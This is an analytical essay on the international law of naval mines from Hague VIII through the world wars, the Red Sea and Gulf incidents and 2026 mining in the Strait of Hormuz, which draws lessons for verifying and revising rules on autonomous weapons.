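In the autumn of 1939 Germany laid magnetic mines without notice in the shipping lanes off eastern England. On 18 November the Dutch liner *Simon Bolivar* struck mines off Harwich and sank, killing more than 80 people. Several other neutral ships sank in the same few days.

Prime minister Neville Chamberlain told the Commons on 21 November that Germany had announced in September it would observe the Hague convention, and he accused it of ignoring the duty to protect peaceful shipping. His humanitarian case was strong, but his legal case under Hague VIII was weak, because the convention covers only contact mines and Poland's participation in the war had kept the treaty out of force. Britain had a better argument under customary law, which gave neutral passenger ships a right not to be attacked without warning.

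In reprisal, Britain issued an order on 27 November authorising the navy to seize goods of German origin or ownership from neutral ships. Britain could already stop contraband on its way to Germany, but since 1856 the major maritime powers had accepted that a neutral flag protects an enemy's ordinary exports. The Netherlands and Japan, which had both lost ships to the mines, were among the countries that protested against the seizures.

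A reprisal is supposed to make the enemy stop breaking the law. This one fell partly on neutral traders, and Germany went on laying mines. Britain had taken much the same measure in March 1915 in response to German submarines. Its use against two different weapons suggests that Britain wanted to stop German exports anyway and used each German breach as the legal ground.

Britain also laid a minefield in the waters of neutral Norway on 8 April 1940 to stop ships carrying iron ore to Germany. This violated Norwegian neutrality, but no article of Hague VIII prohibits mining neutral waters.

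### Mines at the Nuremberg trial

The international tribunal at Nuremberg dealt with mines mainly as a cover for submarine attacks. Under a protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first taking everyone on board to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. On 18 January 1940 the German command authorised submarines to sink ships without warning in waters near enemy coasts where "the use of mines can be pretended". It exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. The order appears in the judgment on Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines. PHDN, a French history site, reproduces the judgment.

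According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), Dönitz's lawyer admitted the deception and explained that it let Germany deny to neutral governments that its submarines had sunk the ships. He said it also confused the British, who sent minesweepers where a submarine had attacked and hunted submarines where a ship had hit a mine. He argued that Britain had done something similar by declaring mine danger zones in which its submarines and aircraft also attacked without limit.

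The judges held that sinking neutral ships in such zones violated the 1936 protocol. But as PHDN shows, they did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law, citing a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak and Admiral Nimitz's testimony that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific. They did not find minelaying itself criminal.

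The deception worked because the rules on mines were looser than the rules on submarines. A sinking that the world would condemn as a submarine attack could pass as an ordinary hazard if a mine seemed to have caused it, so the weak rules on mines made the strict rules on submarines easier to break.

### The rules one by one

Measured against the text, as if the convention had been in force, the record looks like this:

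| Rule | 1914–18 | 1939–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting mines must go dead within an hour (Article I) | Breaches alleged, as in the Adriatic | Uncertain |
| Moored mines must go dead when they break loose (Article I) | Probably breached by both sides | Not applicable to magnetic mines |
| No mining of enemy ports solely to stop trade (Article II) | Not applicable to Germany and France, which had excluded it; easy for others to evade | Not applicable to magnetic mines; easy to evade with contact mines |
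| Precautions for peaceful shipping (Article III) | Openly breached by Germany, on the British account; partly observed by Britain | Ignored by Germany, but the text did not cover magnetic mines |
| Notice of danger zones (Article III) | Not given by Germany, on the British account; observed in form by Britain, with zones too large to be much use | Ignored by Germany for magnetic mines; observed in form by Britain |
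| Rules for neutrals that mine their own waters (Article IV) | Little tested | Little tested |
| Removal after the war (Article V) | Partly observed | Partly observed |
| Conversion of old mines (Article VI) | Easy to evade, since it had no deadline | Same |

Much of the conduct that angered neutrals did not breach the rules. The 1907 rules allowed a navy to mine the high seas, put a minefield across a trade route and declare an entire sea dangerous, and they allowed the barrage of 1918. The clearest breaches involved mines that stayed live after breaking loose and minefields laid without any precautions.

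### Why the rules broke down

Military value explains much of what states did. Bagby notes that Germany had planned before the war to immediately mine English ports to delay the mobilisation of the British fleet. Austria-Hungary had fitted all its naval vessels for minelaying. Military value explains less about Britain, which neglected mines before 1914 and took three years to use them well. Britain decided to lay mines in September 1914 more because it feared submarines and wanted to stop trade through Rotterdam than because it had confidence in the weapon.

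Britain said it was acting in reprisal, and the order of events supports this, since Germany laid mines first. But a government that only wanted to make its enemy obey the rules would presumably have offered to stop if the enemy did. In February 1915 the United States gave both sides a chance to agree on limits. It proposed that neither lay drifting mines, that moored mines become harmless on breaking loose, and that navies lay moored mines on the high seas only for defence, within cannon range of harbours. *On the Seas*, a newspaper report of the time, describes the plan as reciprocal concessions based more on convenience than on legal right.

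Germany accepted the limits on drifting mines and on how mines were built but would not give up laying moored mines offensively. Britain denounced German conduct and announced that it would cut off all German supplies. Each government cared more about keeping its own freedom of action than about getting the other to comply. Reprisal therefore explains when Britain laid mines and how it publicly justified doing so better than it explains why.

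Reprisals also led to further reprisals. Britain presented its military area as an answer to German mines, and Germany then presented its submarine zone of February 1915 as an answer to the British area. The Nuremberg judges later wrote that Germany had used operational zones in the First World War and that Britain had adopted them in retaliation. Britain's zone came first if a zone means an area that a belligerent declares dangerous to all shipping, but Germany's came first if it means an area where submarines sink neutrals on sight.

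Weak wording explains most of what Britain did with its notices, and why any navy could easily avoid Article II. Some lawyers had expected this. Lord Loreburn, a former British lord chancellor, dismissed some of the provisions as little more than "benevolent expressions", according to *The Use of Submarine Mines*. But vague wording cannot explain the failure to make loose mines harmless, because that rule was precise. Poor engineering and old stock that navies had not replaced are likelier causes.

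Secrecy made the other causes worse. Germany could mine a trade route at night without announcing it, and Britain could blame neutral trawlers without evidence. Navies also deceived each other for ordinary military reasons. The British laid dummy minefields, which the Germans discovered only after the war. Secrecy mattered less where the culprit was known, since Germany kept mining the North Sea after the *Königin Luise* was caught laying mines there.

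This evidence suggests that military interest, whether in sinking ships or stopping trade, was the main reason states kept or broke the rules. Navies mostly kept the rules that put them at little military disadvantage. For example, Britain announced the areas it wanted to close and tried to limit the life of its mines in waters it wanted to use again. Reprisal gave governments a respectable reason for breaking the more restrictive rules, though weak wording often let them do what they wanted without breaking any.

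### Whether arms control failed

Dunley concludes that arms control failed. He argues that it can succeed only if the disadvantages of using a weapon outweigh the advantages and governments are transparent enough to trust each other. Levie (1972) similarly concluded in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the mining campaigns of both wars amply demonstrated how inadequate the 1907 rules were.

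The international lawyer Steven Haines accepts that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. But in a passage quoted by Plotnikov, he argues that its rules became customary for contact mines and, combined with other custom, led to the San Remo Manual's rules for all mines. Tucker (1957), in *The Law of War and Neutrality at Sea*, also warned against seeing the two wars as one long spell of "lawlessness".

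Dunley and Haines disagree partly about what counts as success. Dunley writes about whether the rules restrained navies in war, and Haines about what the law came to require afterwards, so both could be right.

Dunley's case would be stronger if cabinet papers and naval orders showed that legal limits played no part in the decision. The British papers of September and October 1914 are some evidence of this, since they deal with American reactions, submarines and Dutch trade. A comparison between parties and non-parties to the convention would also help. Russia never joined, so if its navy laid mines with about as much care for neutral ships as Germany's did, the treaty probably made little difference.

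Haines's case would be stronger if navies had given up a real military advantage because they believed the law required it. Britain's 1917 concession to the Dutch and Danes comes closest, but it was small and resulted from diplomatic pressure. Peacetime military manuals are better evidence. Plotnikov looked at several countries' manuals and found that they either apply the rules to every type of mine or leave open whether the rules extend beyond contact mines.

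Manuals show what governments accept as law but not what a navy would do in a long war at sea, and there has been no naval war on the scale of 1939–45 to test that. Dunley has the stronger case about conduct in the world wars, but Haines is more convincing about the law, because governments kept writing the principles of Hague VIII into their own rules after two wars in which they had often disregarded them.

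### The same causes applied to autonomous weapons

Military interest would probably affect an agreement on autonomous weapons even more than it affected Hague VIII. Armies already use these weapons, and jamming gives them a reason to rely less on human operators. The record on mines suggests that states would most reliably keep duties that also help their own forces. An army does not want its drones to attack its own vehicles or stay dangerous on ground that its troops are about to enter, so states might keep limits on area and duration. A ban on attacking supply lorries would be much harder to keep.

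The 2026 elements give governments plenty of room by saying they should be able to shut down a weapon "where feasible". That phrase would be as easy to invoke as "military exigencies" was in December 1914. Even a precise rule may fail if the equipment does not work, as the rule on loose mines did, so it would need to require tests and set a date for replacing old stock.

With autonomous weapons, accusations and reprisals could come faster than in 1914, when Britain took two months to follow Germany in laying mines. Drone software can change in days, and one strike on civilians might convince a government that its enemy had removed the limits on its drones. The accusation might be false, like Asquith's about the minefield off Ireland.

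Today, states that have joined Additional Protocol I may not attack civilians in reprisal, although some joined with reservations. But the ban is in a part of the protocol that, as Letts points out, largely leaves out fighting at sea. The ban also does not stop an army from responding to an enemy's unlawful weapon by using the same weapon against enemy soldiers. A treaty could close that gap by forbidding the weapon even as a reprisal.

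Neutral countries would probably have less influence over the use of autonomous weapons than they had over mines. In 1914 mines endangered American, Dutch and Scandinavian ships, so their governments had their own reasons to object, and the belligerents cared what the American government thought. An autonomous drone that kills people inside a country at war usually harms nobody from a neutral country. Pressure from other governments would therefore depend on their concern for the law and for the victims, except at sea, where neutral ships would again be at risk.

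The disguise that Germany used for its submarines also points to a risk with autonomous weapons. If the rules for these weapons were looser than those for strikes that people order, a commander could blame an unlawful attack on a machine's error. The 2026 elements address this by stating that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but someone would still have to establish who activated the weapon and with what settings.

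### Reciprocity in modern treaties

Modern treaties on the law of war no longer contain clauses like Article VII. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, parties remain bound towards each other even if another state in the war has not joined. They must also apply the conventions to a state that has not joined but accepts and applies them. The CCW has the same rule for its protocols, so that rule would cover a new protocol on autonomous weapons unless the negotiators changed it.

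In 1914 this rule would have made a large difference. Germany and Austria-Hungary would have owed the duties of Hague VIII to Britain, France, Belgium and Japan, even though Serbia and Russia were not parties to it. They would have owed Russia nothing under the treaty, so Germany could have laid different mines in the Baltic from those in the North Sea. A navy might not want to buy two kinds of mine, so the treaty could have made its mines safer everywhere. But a navy could also have chosen less safe mines for use against an enemy outside the treaty, then used them against everyone.

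The CCW therefore still depends partly on reciprocity. If Poland joined a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not, the protocol would not restrict Poland in a war between the two, unless Russia accepted and applied it. Exposed states should find such a protocol easier to join than a treaty that binds them whatever their enemy does.

The Ottawa Convention is a treaty of that stricter kind. Its parties promised never to use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, even against an enemy that does. The five countries on Russia's border that decided to leave it still took reciprocity into account, but they could not suspend their obligations towards Russia alone, so they withdrew completely.

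A treaty can at least stop a state from withdrawing during a war. Under the CCW, withdrawal takes effect after a year, and a state that is then fighting stays bound until the conflict ends. The Ottawa Convention also delays withdrawal during a war. Hague VIII required only six months' notice, so a belligerent could have withdrawn mid-war.

If states choose a non-binding document, a government could depart from its rules without withdrawing or waiting for its enemy to break them first. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution would still apply, since they are customary and do not depend on what the enemy does. The specific limits on targets, area and duration would be the easiest to abandon, because the document would be their only basis wherever they went further than existing law.

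## Finding out who laid a mine and whether the rules were kept

Hague VIII provides for no inspections, reports on how navies build their mines, or procedure for investigating an explosion. Each government had to make its own case against the others, and in 1914 Asquith was wrong about the minefield off Ireland.

Another convention of 1907, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, offered commissions of inquiry, but only if both sides agreed to one. The Netherlands and Germany used this procedure over the *Tubantia*, a Dutch liner that sank in the southern North Sea in March 1916. Fragments of a German torpedo were found in its lifeboats. Germany said a submarine had fired that torpedo at a British warship ten days earlier, and that it had missed and drifted. If so, the torpedo had stayed live after missing, which Article I forbids. In 1922 a commission of Dutch, German, Danish and Swedish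 naval officers under a Swiss chairman found that a German submarine had torpedoed the liner, but could not decide whether the captain had known what he was firing at. The inquiry depended on physical evidence and Germany's consent, and it had to wait for the end of the war.

### Capability, authorship and lawful use

After a mine explodes, an investigator has to establish what the mine could do, who laid it, and whether they laid and announced it lawfully. The best evidence of what it could do is an intact mine from the same field, which a team can take apart. To show who laid it, the investigator needs a witness, a captured ship or the minelayer's records. Whether the laying was lawful depends on where the mines were, what traffic passed there and what warnings ships received.

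An investigation can establish that a mine was laid unlawfully without establishing who laid it. In April 2017 a vehicle belonging to international monitors hit a mine on a road in eastern Ukraine, and an American paramedic died. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that states set up under Additional Protocol I, led the forensic inquiry. It identified the probable type of anti-vehicle mine and concluded that laying such a mine on a road civilians used broke the law of war, whoever had done it. Its mandate did not include naming the people responsible.

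### The Red Sea, 1984

Between July and September 1984, explosions damaged about 19 merchant ships in the Gulf of Suez and the southern Red Sea, but none sank. A caller speaking for a group named Islamic Jihad claimed to have laid 190 mines but offered no proof. Egypt asked for help, and American, British, French and Italian crews searched the seabed.

Suspicion soon centred on the *Ghat*, a Libyan cargo ferry. It had entered the Suez Canal from the north on 6 July, three days before the first explosion. Its declared destination was the Ethiopian port of Assab. The round trip normally took about eight days, but the *Ghat* took fifteen. A ferry with a stern door can drop mines at night without special equipment.

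In September British divers recovered an intact mine from the Gulf of Suez, a recent Soviet-made influence mine that lay on the seabed. The navies took it apart and learned a good deal about what had been damaging the ships, but little about who had laid it, because the Soviet Union had supplied mines to several countries besides Libya. Nobody had seen the *Ghat* lay anything, and by the time anyone suspected the ferry it had returned to Libya. Libya denied involvement.

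Whoever laid the mines almost certainly broke the law. They had mined a busy international waterway in peacetime without warning anyone, which the Corfu Channel judgment had already treated as unlawful. But a court can hold only an identified state responsible, and no government brought a case.

### The Gulf in 1987–88 and the Oil Platforms judgment

Three years later, American forces saw a ship laying mines, whereas the Red Sea investigators had no witness. During the Iran-Iraq War, mines had been damaging tankers in the Persian Gulf, including the *Bridgeton*, which was under American escort when it was hit in July 1987. On the night of 21 September, US helicopter crews with night-vision equipment watched the Iranian vessel *Iran Ajr* dropping mines northeast of Bahrain. They opened fire, and a boarding party found more mines on deck and took the surviving crew prisoner. Iran maintained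 that the ship had only been transporting the mines.

On 14 April 1988 lookouts on the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* saw mines ahead. The ship struck one while trying to back out along its own wake. The explosion broke the keel and injured ten sailors. Divers then found other moored mines nearby, with serial numbers that matched the series found on the *Iran Ajr*. Both sets followed a Russian design from 1908, so nobody disputed what they could do. Four days after the explosion, American forces destroyed two Iranian oil complexes, Salman and Nasr, and claimed self-defence.

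Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which gave judgment in the *Oil Platforms* case on 6 November 2003. To justify its strikes, the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it. The judges noted that both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time, so proof that Iran had laid other mines did not show that it had laid the one that hit the *Samuel B. Roberts*. They called the matching serial numbers "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They also found no proof that the mine that hit the *Bridgeton*, or the mines the *Iran Ajr* was accused of laying, were meant specifically to harm American ships. They left open whether mining a single warship could justify self-defence.

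Iran very probably laid the mine that hit the frigate. The explosion destroyed the mine's serial number, but it had been among a group of Iranian mines, where an Iraqi one was unlikely to end up. The judges required more than probability because a finding against Iran would have excused an armed attack. That caution is defensible, though Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that her colleagues never said how much proof they required. Without a stated standard, a navy that finds mines cannot know what evidence it should collect.

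The same court had accepted indirect evidence against Albania in 1949 because that evidence left no other explanation. In the Gulf, a second minelayer was active, so there was another possible explanation.

### What Iran laid in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after Israel and the United States attacked the country in late February 2026, according to Reuters' *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026). Before the war, the strait carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. During the spring, Iran's Revolutionary Guards used small boats to lay mines, apparently mainly in the Traffic Separation Scheme, the established shipping lanes that keep inbound and outbound ships apart.

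The number of mines remains uncertain. On 26 June the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated that about 80 lay in the lanes, according to Bloomberg's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). In July Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told an interviewer that he knew the figure but that some of the intelligence was classified. *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says* (Schuler, 2026) reports the interview and an estimate of Iran's stockpile. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had told Congress in May that air strikes had destroyed more than 90% of some 8,000 stored mines. Even if he was right, Iran could have kept several hundred, many times the UN agency's estimate for the lanes.

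Caudle said the motive was to control traffic. Mines in the middle of the strait would force ships to pass close to the Iranian shore, where Iran could supervise them and one day charge tolls. He was speaking for Iran's enemy, but what happened to shipping fits his account. Traffic split between a route along the Omani coast, which the United States coordinated, and one nearer Iran, which Iran controlled. Iran also said publicly that ships needed its permission to pass.

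Reuters reports that the Iranian government repeatedly warned vessels to stay out of lanes it had not approved because they might strike mines. The Revolutionary Guards added that ships on unauthorised routes would face serious consequences. These warnings did not give the positions of the mines, and a captain could take them as safety notices or as threats.

An interim peace deal in June made Iran responsible for removing the mines in the Strait of Hormuz. About a week later, Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether the work had made any progress, and attacks on ships soon resumed. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in late August that only Iran knew where the mines were. That statement comes close to admitting that Iran laid them. It also made their positions a bargaining tool,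 as the United States had done with its unfinished sweep off Haiphong in 1973.

### The clearance and the rival claims

American forces began preparing to clear the strait on 11 April, when two destroyers sailed through it. Navy divers, commandos and aircraft then worked on the lanes, and on 27 August Cooper announced that they had finished, as Schuler reported in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Cooper did not say how many mines his forces had removed.

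By then President Trump had twice made a broader claim. The second time, according to Schuler (2026), in *Trump Says U.S. Navy Has Cleared All Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, he wrote that the navy had removed or detonated all the mines in the strait's "International Waters". On the same day the Joint Maritime Information Center, a multinational office that advises merchant ships, warned that there might still be drifting or uncharted mines. The statements of the following months covered different areas and were not always in direct conflict:

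| Date (2026) | Who | Claim | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Trump | All mines removed or detonated | The strait |
| 25 August | Trump | All mines removed or detonated | "International Waters" of the strait |
| 25 August | Joint Maritime Information Center | Danger areas still active, clearance continuing | In and near the lanes, and the wider strait |
| 27 August | Cooper | Mines cleared | The established lanes |
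| 9 November | Revolutionary Guards | American claims are lies; strait closed | The strait |
| 30 November | US Central Command | Clear of mines | Primary transit routes |

The Guards' statement comes from *‘Sheer lies’: IRGC rejects Trump’s claims of Hormuz control, mine clearance* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Trump's phrase was also unclear. The strait is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so the 12-mile territorial seas of Iran and Oman cover all of it there, and strictly there are no international waters to clear.

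Cooper's narrower claim is plausible, and the maritime centre's warnings do not contradict it, because a navy can sweep two lanes thoroughly and still miss a mine that has come loose from a field elsewhere. But without a count of the mines removed, nobody outside the US military can compare the result with the UN agency's estimate of 80, and merchant captains cannot tell how many mines may remain.

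A cleared lane can also be mined again. About a week after the announcement, American forces attacked Iranian minelaying equipment. At about the same time, *US cleared Hormuz mines* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported that Iran might use rockets to drop mines back into the lanes. On 29 November an American aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat that, according to Central Command, was about to lay mines. The command released footage of the strike (Schuler, *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Because the boat had no crew and was destroyed, it left investigators much less evidence than the *Iran Ajr* did in 1987, when they had captured mines and a crew to question.

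### Iran's reports of ships hitting mines

In most earlier disputes the suspected minelayer denied everything, but in the autumn of 2026 Iran kept reporting mine strikes and the United States denied the reports.

In mid-September the Revolutionary Guards announced that the Panama-flagged tanker *El Gaia* had hit a mine and caught fire. US Central Command said that an Iranian missile had disabled the ship in August and that an Iranian drone had hit it again while it lay off Oman (Schuler, *U.S. Rejects Iran’s Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe*, 2026). The US military was still rejecting Iranian claims of mine strikes in late October (Hilotin, *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'*, 2026). By 21 November the Guards were reporting mine strikes daily, and naval experts had become suspicious (Stickings and Watkins, *Iran exaggerates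 Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, 2026).

The Guards said five tankers had hit mines on 1 December, and Iran's regular navy reported another early the next day. On 4 December the Guards said three more, which they did not name, had hit mines since the previous night. Reuters could not verify that report (*Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines*, 2026).

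The American traffic figures give some idea of how likely this is. Central Command counted 1,500 ships under its protection by 27 August and more than 4,000 by 30 November, an average of about 26 a day between those dates. Five tankers in one day would be nearly a fifth of that traffic. If mines had caused losses on that scale in lanes that thousands of ships had just used, the route would have emptied within days. The comparison is rough, since other vessels also use the strait and some switch off their tracking signals.

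Ships were certainly being set on fire. A Reuters photograph of 2 December shows smoke rising from a vessel off the Omani coast, and British and multinational monitors had recorded many projectile attacks. Iran has reasons to call such an attack a mine strike. Doing so blames the captain for leaving the approved route, draws attention away from Iranian missiles, and frightens other crews away from the Omani side. Germany similarly used mines in 1940 as cover for attacks by its submarines. The United States also has a motive for its denials, because each confirmed mine strike would cast doubt on the clearance.

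A surveyor examining a ship in dry dock could often tell from the damage whether a mine had caused it. A mine explodes in the water and breaks the hull from below, while a missile or drone usually strikes the side or the deck. The projectile that hit the tanker *Al Salam II* on 25 August left a small hole just above the waterline.

Exaggerated reports also make it harder to protect ships. A captain who has heard daily reports of mine strikes that did not happen may ignore a warning about a real minefield.

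### Which rules bind Iran and the United States

Almost no treaty on mines binds both Iran and the United States. Hague VIII applies only if every country in a war is a party to it. The United States ratified it in 1909, but Iran never did and Israel never joined, so it does not apply to this war. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea or Additional Protocol I. Iran is also not a party to the CCW, whose landmine protocol does not cover anti-ship mines.

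That leaves the customary duties of distinction, precaution and notice. Iran's general warnings partly meet the duty of notice, since even Article III would not require much more. They do less to meet the duty to take precautions, because mines in a shipping lane mostly endanger tankers.

Iran's mining would be harder to defend under the San Remo Manual. Iran could cite its own corridor as the alternative route that the manual requires when a strait is mined, but ships need Iran's permission to use it, so it does not provide the free passage that the rule is meant to preserve. The main lanes also run largely through Omani waters, so if Oman is neutral, mining them breaks the manual's ban on mining neutral waters. However, the manual is not a treaty, and Iran disputes that states outside the law of the sea convention can claim the convention's right of passage through straits.

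After the Corfu Channel ruling against Britain's sweep, the United States would have a stronger legal case for sweeping Omani waters if Oman agreed. Oman has meanwhile been working with Iran on a separate plan for a temporary corridor and joint mine clearance. The search would then at least include Iran, which knows where the mines are.

### Software that changes after an inspection

Most of what a mine will do is built into its hardware, although newer influence mines have settings that a crew can change. Once the British team had opened the mine from the Gulf of Suez, it could expect others of the same type to work the same way. But two drones with the same hardware may run different software. An inspector might test a drone in March and find that it attacks only radars, and an update in April could add lorries or people to its targets without changing how it looks.

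Cryptography could help inspectors check that a weapon carries the approved software without the state handing over its code each time. A computer can calculate a short string of characters, called a hash, from any file, and changing even one character in the file produces a different hash. An inspector could record the hash of the approved software and later compare it with the hash of the software found in a depot weapon or a wreck.

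This works only if the inspector can get hold of the weapon and trusts the device that reads it. A matching hash shows that the software is unchanged, but not how it will behave, which is usually harder to establish for a program built on machine learning. The weapon may also depend on things outside it. Conn (2025) notes that autonomous weapons combine internal code and sensors with external networks and users' inputs, so an error in one part can cause errors in others.

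When a ship hits a mine, divers can still find the other mines in the field. A drone destroys itself, and its fragments may look the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Any surviving evidence of which one chose it would mostly be data on the attacker's own computers.

### What the 2026 elements leave to each state

The GGE on LAWS never came close to creating an international inspection system. Under its December 2025 draft, each state should review the legality of its own weapons and is only encouraged to exchange "relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. States must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations, but the draft does not require them to report incidents to other governments or admit outside investigators.

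In the first days of September 2026, several delegations tried to widen this, according to the United Nations transcript. Peru was willing to accept "effective mechanisms" without the word "internal". Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate is customary law and not solely a matter of a state's internal jurisdiction. But Mozambique preferred to let each state decide how to carry out the duty.

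On 3 September the chair, den Bosch, told the group that he had cut one of these paragraphs to its essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. He seems to have meant the paragraph on investigations, so the final text was unlikely to be stronger on this point than the December draft.

The same meetings discussed when a software change should require a new legal review. The December draft asked for one when a modification has a "significant" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. Britain wanted "material" instead, a term more familiar to legal reviewers, and den Bosch adopted it throughout the text. Under either word, the state that wrote the update decides whether it is big enough to review, so a change that its engineers consider minor may never reach a lawyer. Ukraine pointed out that some states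 outside Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews, have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

The delegates also argued over whether weapons should be "traceable". Britain explained that engineers call a system traceable when they can reconstruct how its data and decisions led to an output, not when they can trace a weapon to a responsible commander. An investigator would need to do both. Britain proposed dropping the word and keeping "explainable", but den Bosch's revision of 3 September kept the paragraph and added an explanation of its terms.

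American policy also keeps checks inside the government. According to Scharre (2023), the Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and, as a new requirement, technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Those personnel work for the department. Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty to require reviews and testing, so in March 2026 it asked delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the part of the text that covers them (Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026)).

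### Logs, reports and joint inquiries

Governments could add several kinds of check without opening their weapons to foreign inspectors:

| Measure | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews that states share | Whether a state considered the law before using the weapon | Later updates may escape review |
| Sealed log of each activation | Who activated the weapon, where, and with what settings | The state must agree to open it |
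| Regular incident reports | Which weapons fail, and how often | States may leave out the worst cases |
| Joint inquiry | The cause of a particular strike | Needs consent and access to the site |

The sealed log could use the same hashing method. When a unit activates a weapon, its computer records the settings and the software version, then sends only a hash of that record to a neutral body, which learns nothing about the attack. If a strike later kills civilians, the state can open the record and anyone can check it against the hash, which would no longer match if an officer had rewritten the record.

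A dishonest state could prepare several records for one attack and later open only the most convenient one. Numbering the records and requiring one for every launch would make this harder, although outsiders would still have to notice a launch that had no record. The state could also refuse to open its records, but refusing would be more awkward than it is now, when a government can say that no record exists.

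Navies could do the same with minefields, and more easily. A belligerent could deposit a sealed chart with the International Maritime Organization and release it when the fighting ends. Under the June deal, the clearance teams in Hormuz would have known from such a chart how many mines to look for.

Negotiators can borrow rules on reports and inquiries from the Ottawa Convention. Its parties report every year on their stockpiles and mined areas, and a meeting of the parties can send a fact-finding mission to a country by majority vote. The parties have preferred to settle doubts through quiet discussion, but an accused state cannot block a mission by voting against it, whereas it could block a decision in the CCW.

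### Checking conduct and checking design

The record on mines supports making rules about what outsiders can observe. The International Court of Justice held Albania and the United States responsible for failing to warn ships, and it did not need to know how the mines worked in either case. No international court has held a state responsible for building a mine that stayed live after breaking loose. Proving that breach requires an intact mine, a test of its switch and evidence of who laid it, whereas proving that a state gave no warning requires only the notices to shipping and the place of the explosion.

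For autonomous weapons, the rules that outsiders could check would cover area, time, notice and perhaps the kind of target. If a state has declared that its weapons will operate only within a ten-by-ten-kilometre area and only until midnight, a strike outside that area or the next morning is evidence of a breach. Satellite pictures and remains on the ground can show such a strike without access to the weapon's software. A rule that a person must exercise judgment over each attack is much harder to check, because outsiders cannot see whether anyone did so.

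Under this approach, a missile that a crew aimed at a target outside the declared box would look like a breach by an autonomous weapon. Negotiators could avoid the problem by applying the limits to every uncrewed weapon of a given type, whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, but armies would object to losing the use of weapons that people steer. Conduct rules also reveal a breach only after the attack, whereas a design rule can prevent one. For example, a factory test of self-destruct devices, like the test behind the landmine protocol's 10% limit, finds the fault before the weapons are used. It makes sense to keep design rules for peacetime testing but not to rely on them to prove breaches in war.

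The experience in Hormuz suggests that we should not expect too much even of conduct rules. Trump said that American satellites were watching every square inch of the strait, yet the two sides could not agree on whether a burning tanker had hit a mine or a missile. The two best-placed witnesses were both fighting the war, and one kept its count of the mines secret. An outside observer would not need either side's consent to examine the ships. The state whose port receives a damaged tanker can send a surveyor aboard and publish the condition of the hull below the waterline.

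## Revising the rules when the weapon changes

Even a clear rule that outsiders can check loses its value if navies switch to a weapon it does not cover. The governments that wrote Hague VIII set a date to reconsider it. They missed the date, and nobody has changed the text since, although Sweden sought a new treaty around 1990.

### The review due in 1916

Article XI of the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* set a first term of seven years, starting on the sixtieth day after the first ratifications reached The Hague. Article XII required the parties to reopen the question of contact mines six months before that term ended, unless a third peace conference had already settled it. The first ratifications arrived on 27 November 1909, according to a copy of the treaty published by the National Security Archive, a research institute. The term therefore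 ran from 26 January 1910 to 26 January 1917, and the review was due on 26 July 1916.

By then the battle of the Somme was in its fourth week, and eight weeks had passed since the British and German fleets fought at Jutland. Governments had expected to hold a third peace conference in about 1915, but it never met.

The war explains why governments missed the date for revisiting the mine rules, but not why they failed to do so in the two decades of peace that followed. They met several times in those years to limit battleships, and in 1930 and 1936 they agreed on rules for submarines that attack merchant ships. They did not take up mines, even though Britain had laid a new type, the magnetic mine, off the Belgian coast in 1918.

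Article XII was easy to neglect. It made no government responsible for calling a meeting and set only one date. Missing that date had no consequence, because under Article XI the convention stayed in force for every state that did not withdraw. A government could also have argued that the duty did not apply in 1916, since Article VII makes all the convention's provisions depend on every belligerent being a party.

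Article XII also made revision risky for anyone who valued the existing rules. A new convention on mines would end the old one as soon as it entered into force, so any protection the negotiators left out would disappear.

### Sweden's draft protocol

Sweden submitted a draft protocol on naval mines to the UN Disarmament Commission in May 1989. All UN members sit on the commission, which makes recommendations but does not negotiate treaties. According to a UN survey of that year's legal work, a group within the commission had been discussing naval arms for several years.

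That November, a delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that updating Hague VIII was one of the measures proposed to modernise the law of naval war, according to the United Nations record. Sweden introduced a resolution there asking only that the commission continue discussing naval disarmament in 1990. The following May, the commission received Sweden's six-page working paper, *A protocol on sea mines* (1990).

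In November 1991 Sweden submitted a new draft to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, this time as an additional protocol to the CCW, which could have made it a binding treaty. The draft's title, Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Naval Mines, follows that of the CCW's landmine protocol. The title leaves out the words "automatic" and "contact", which suggests that Sweden meant to cover mines of every kind.

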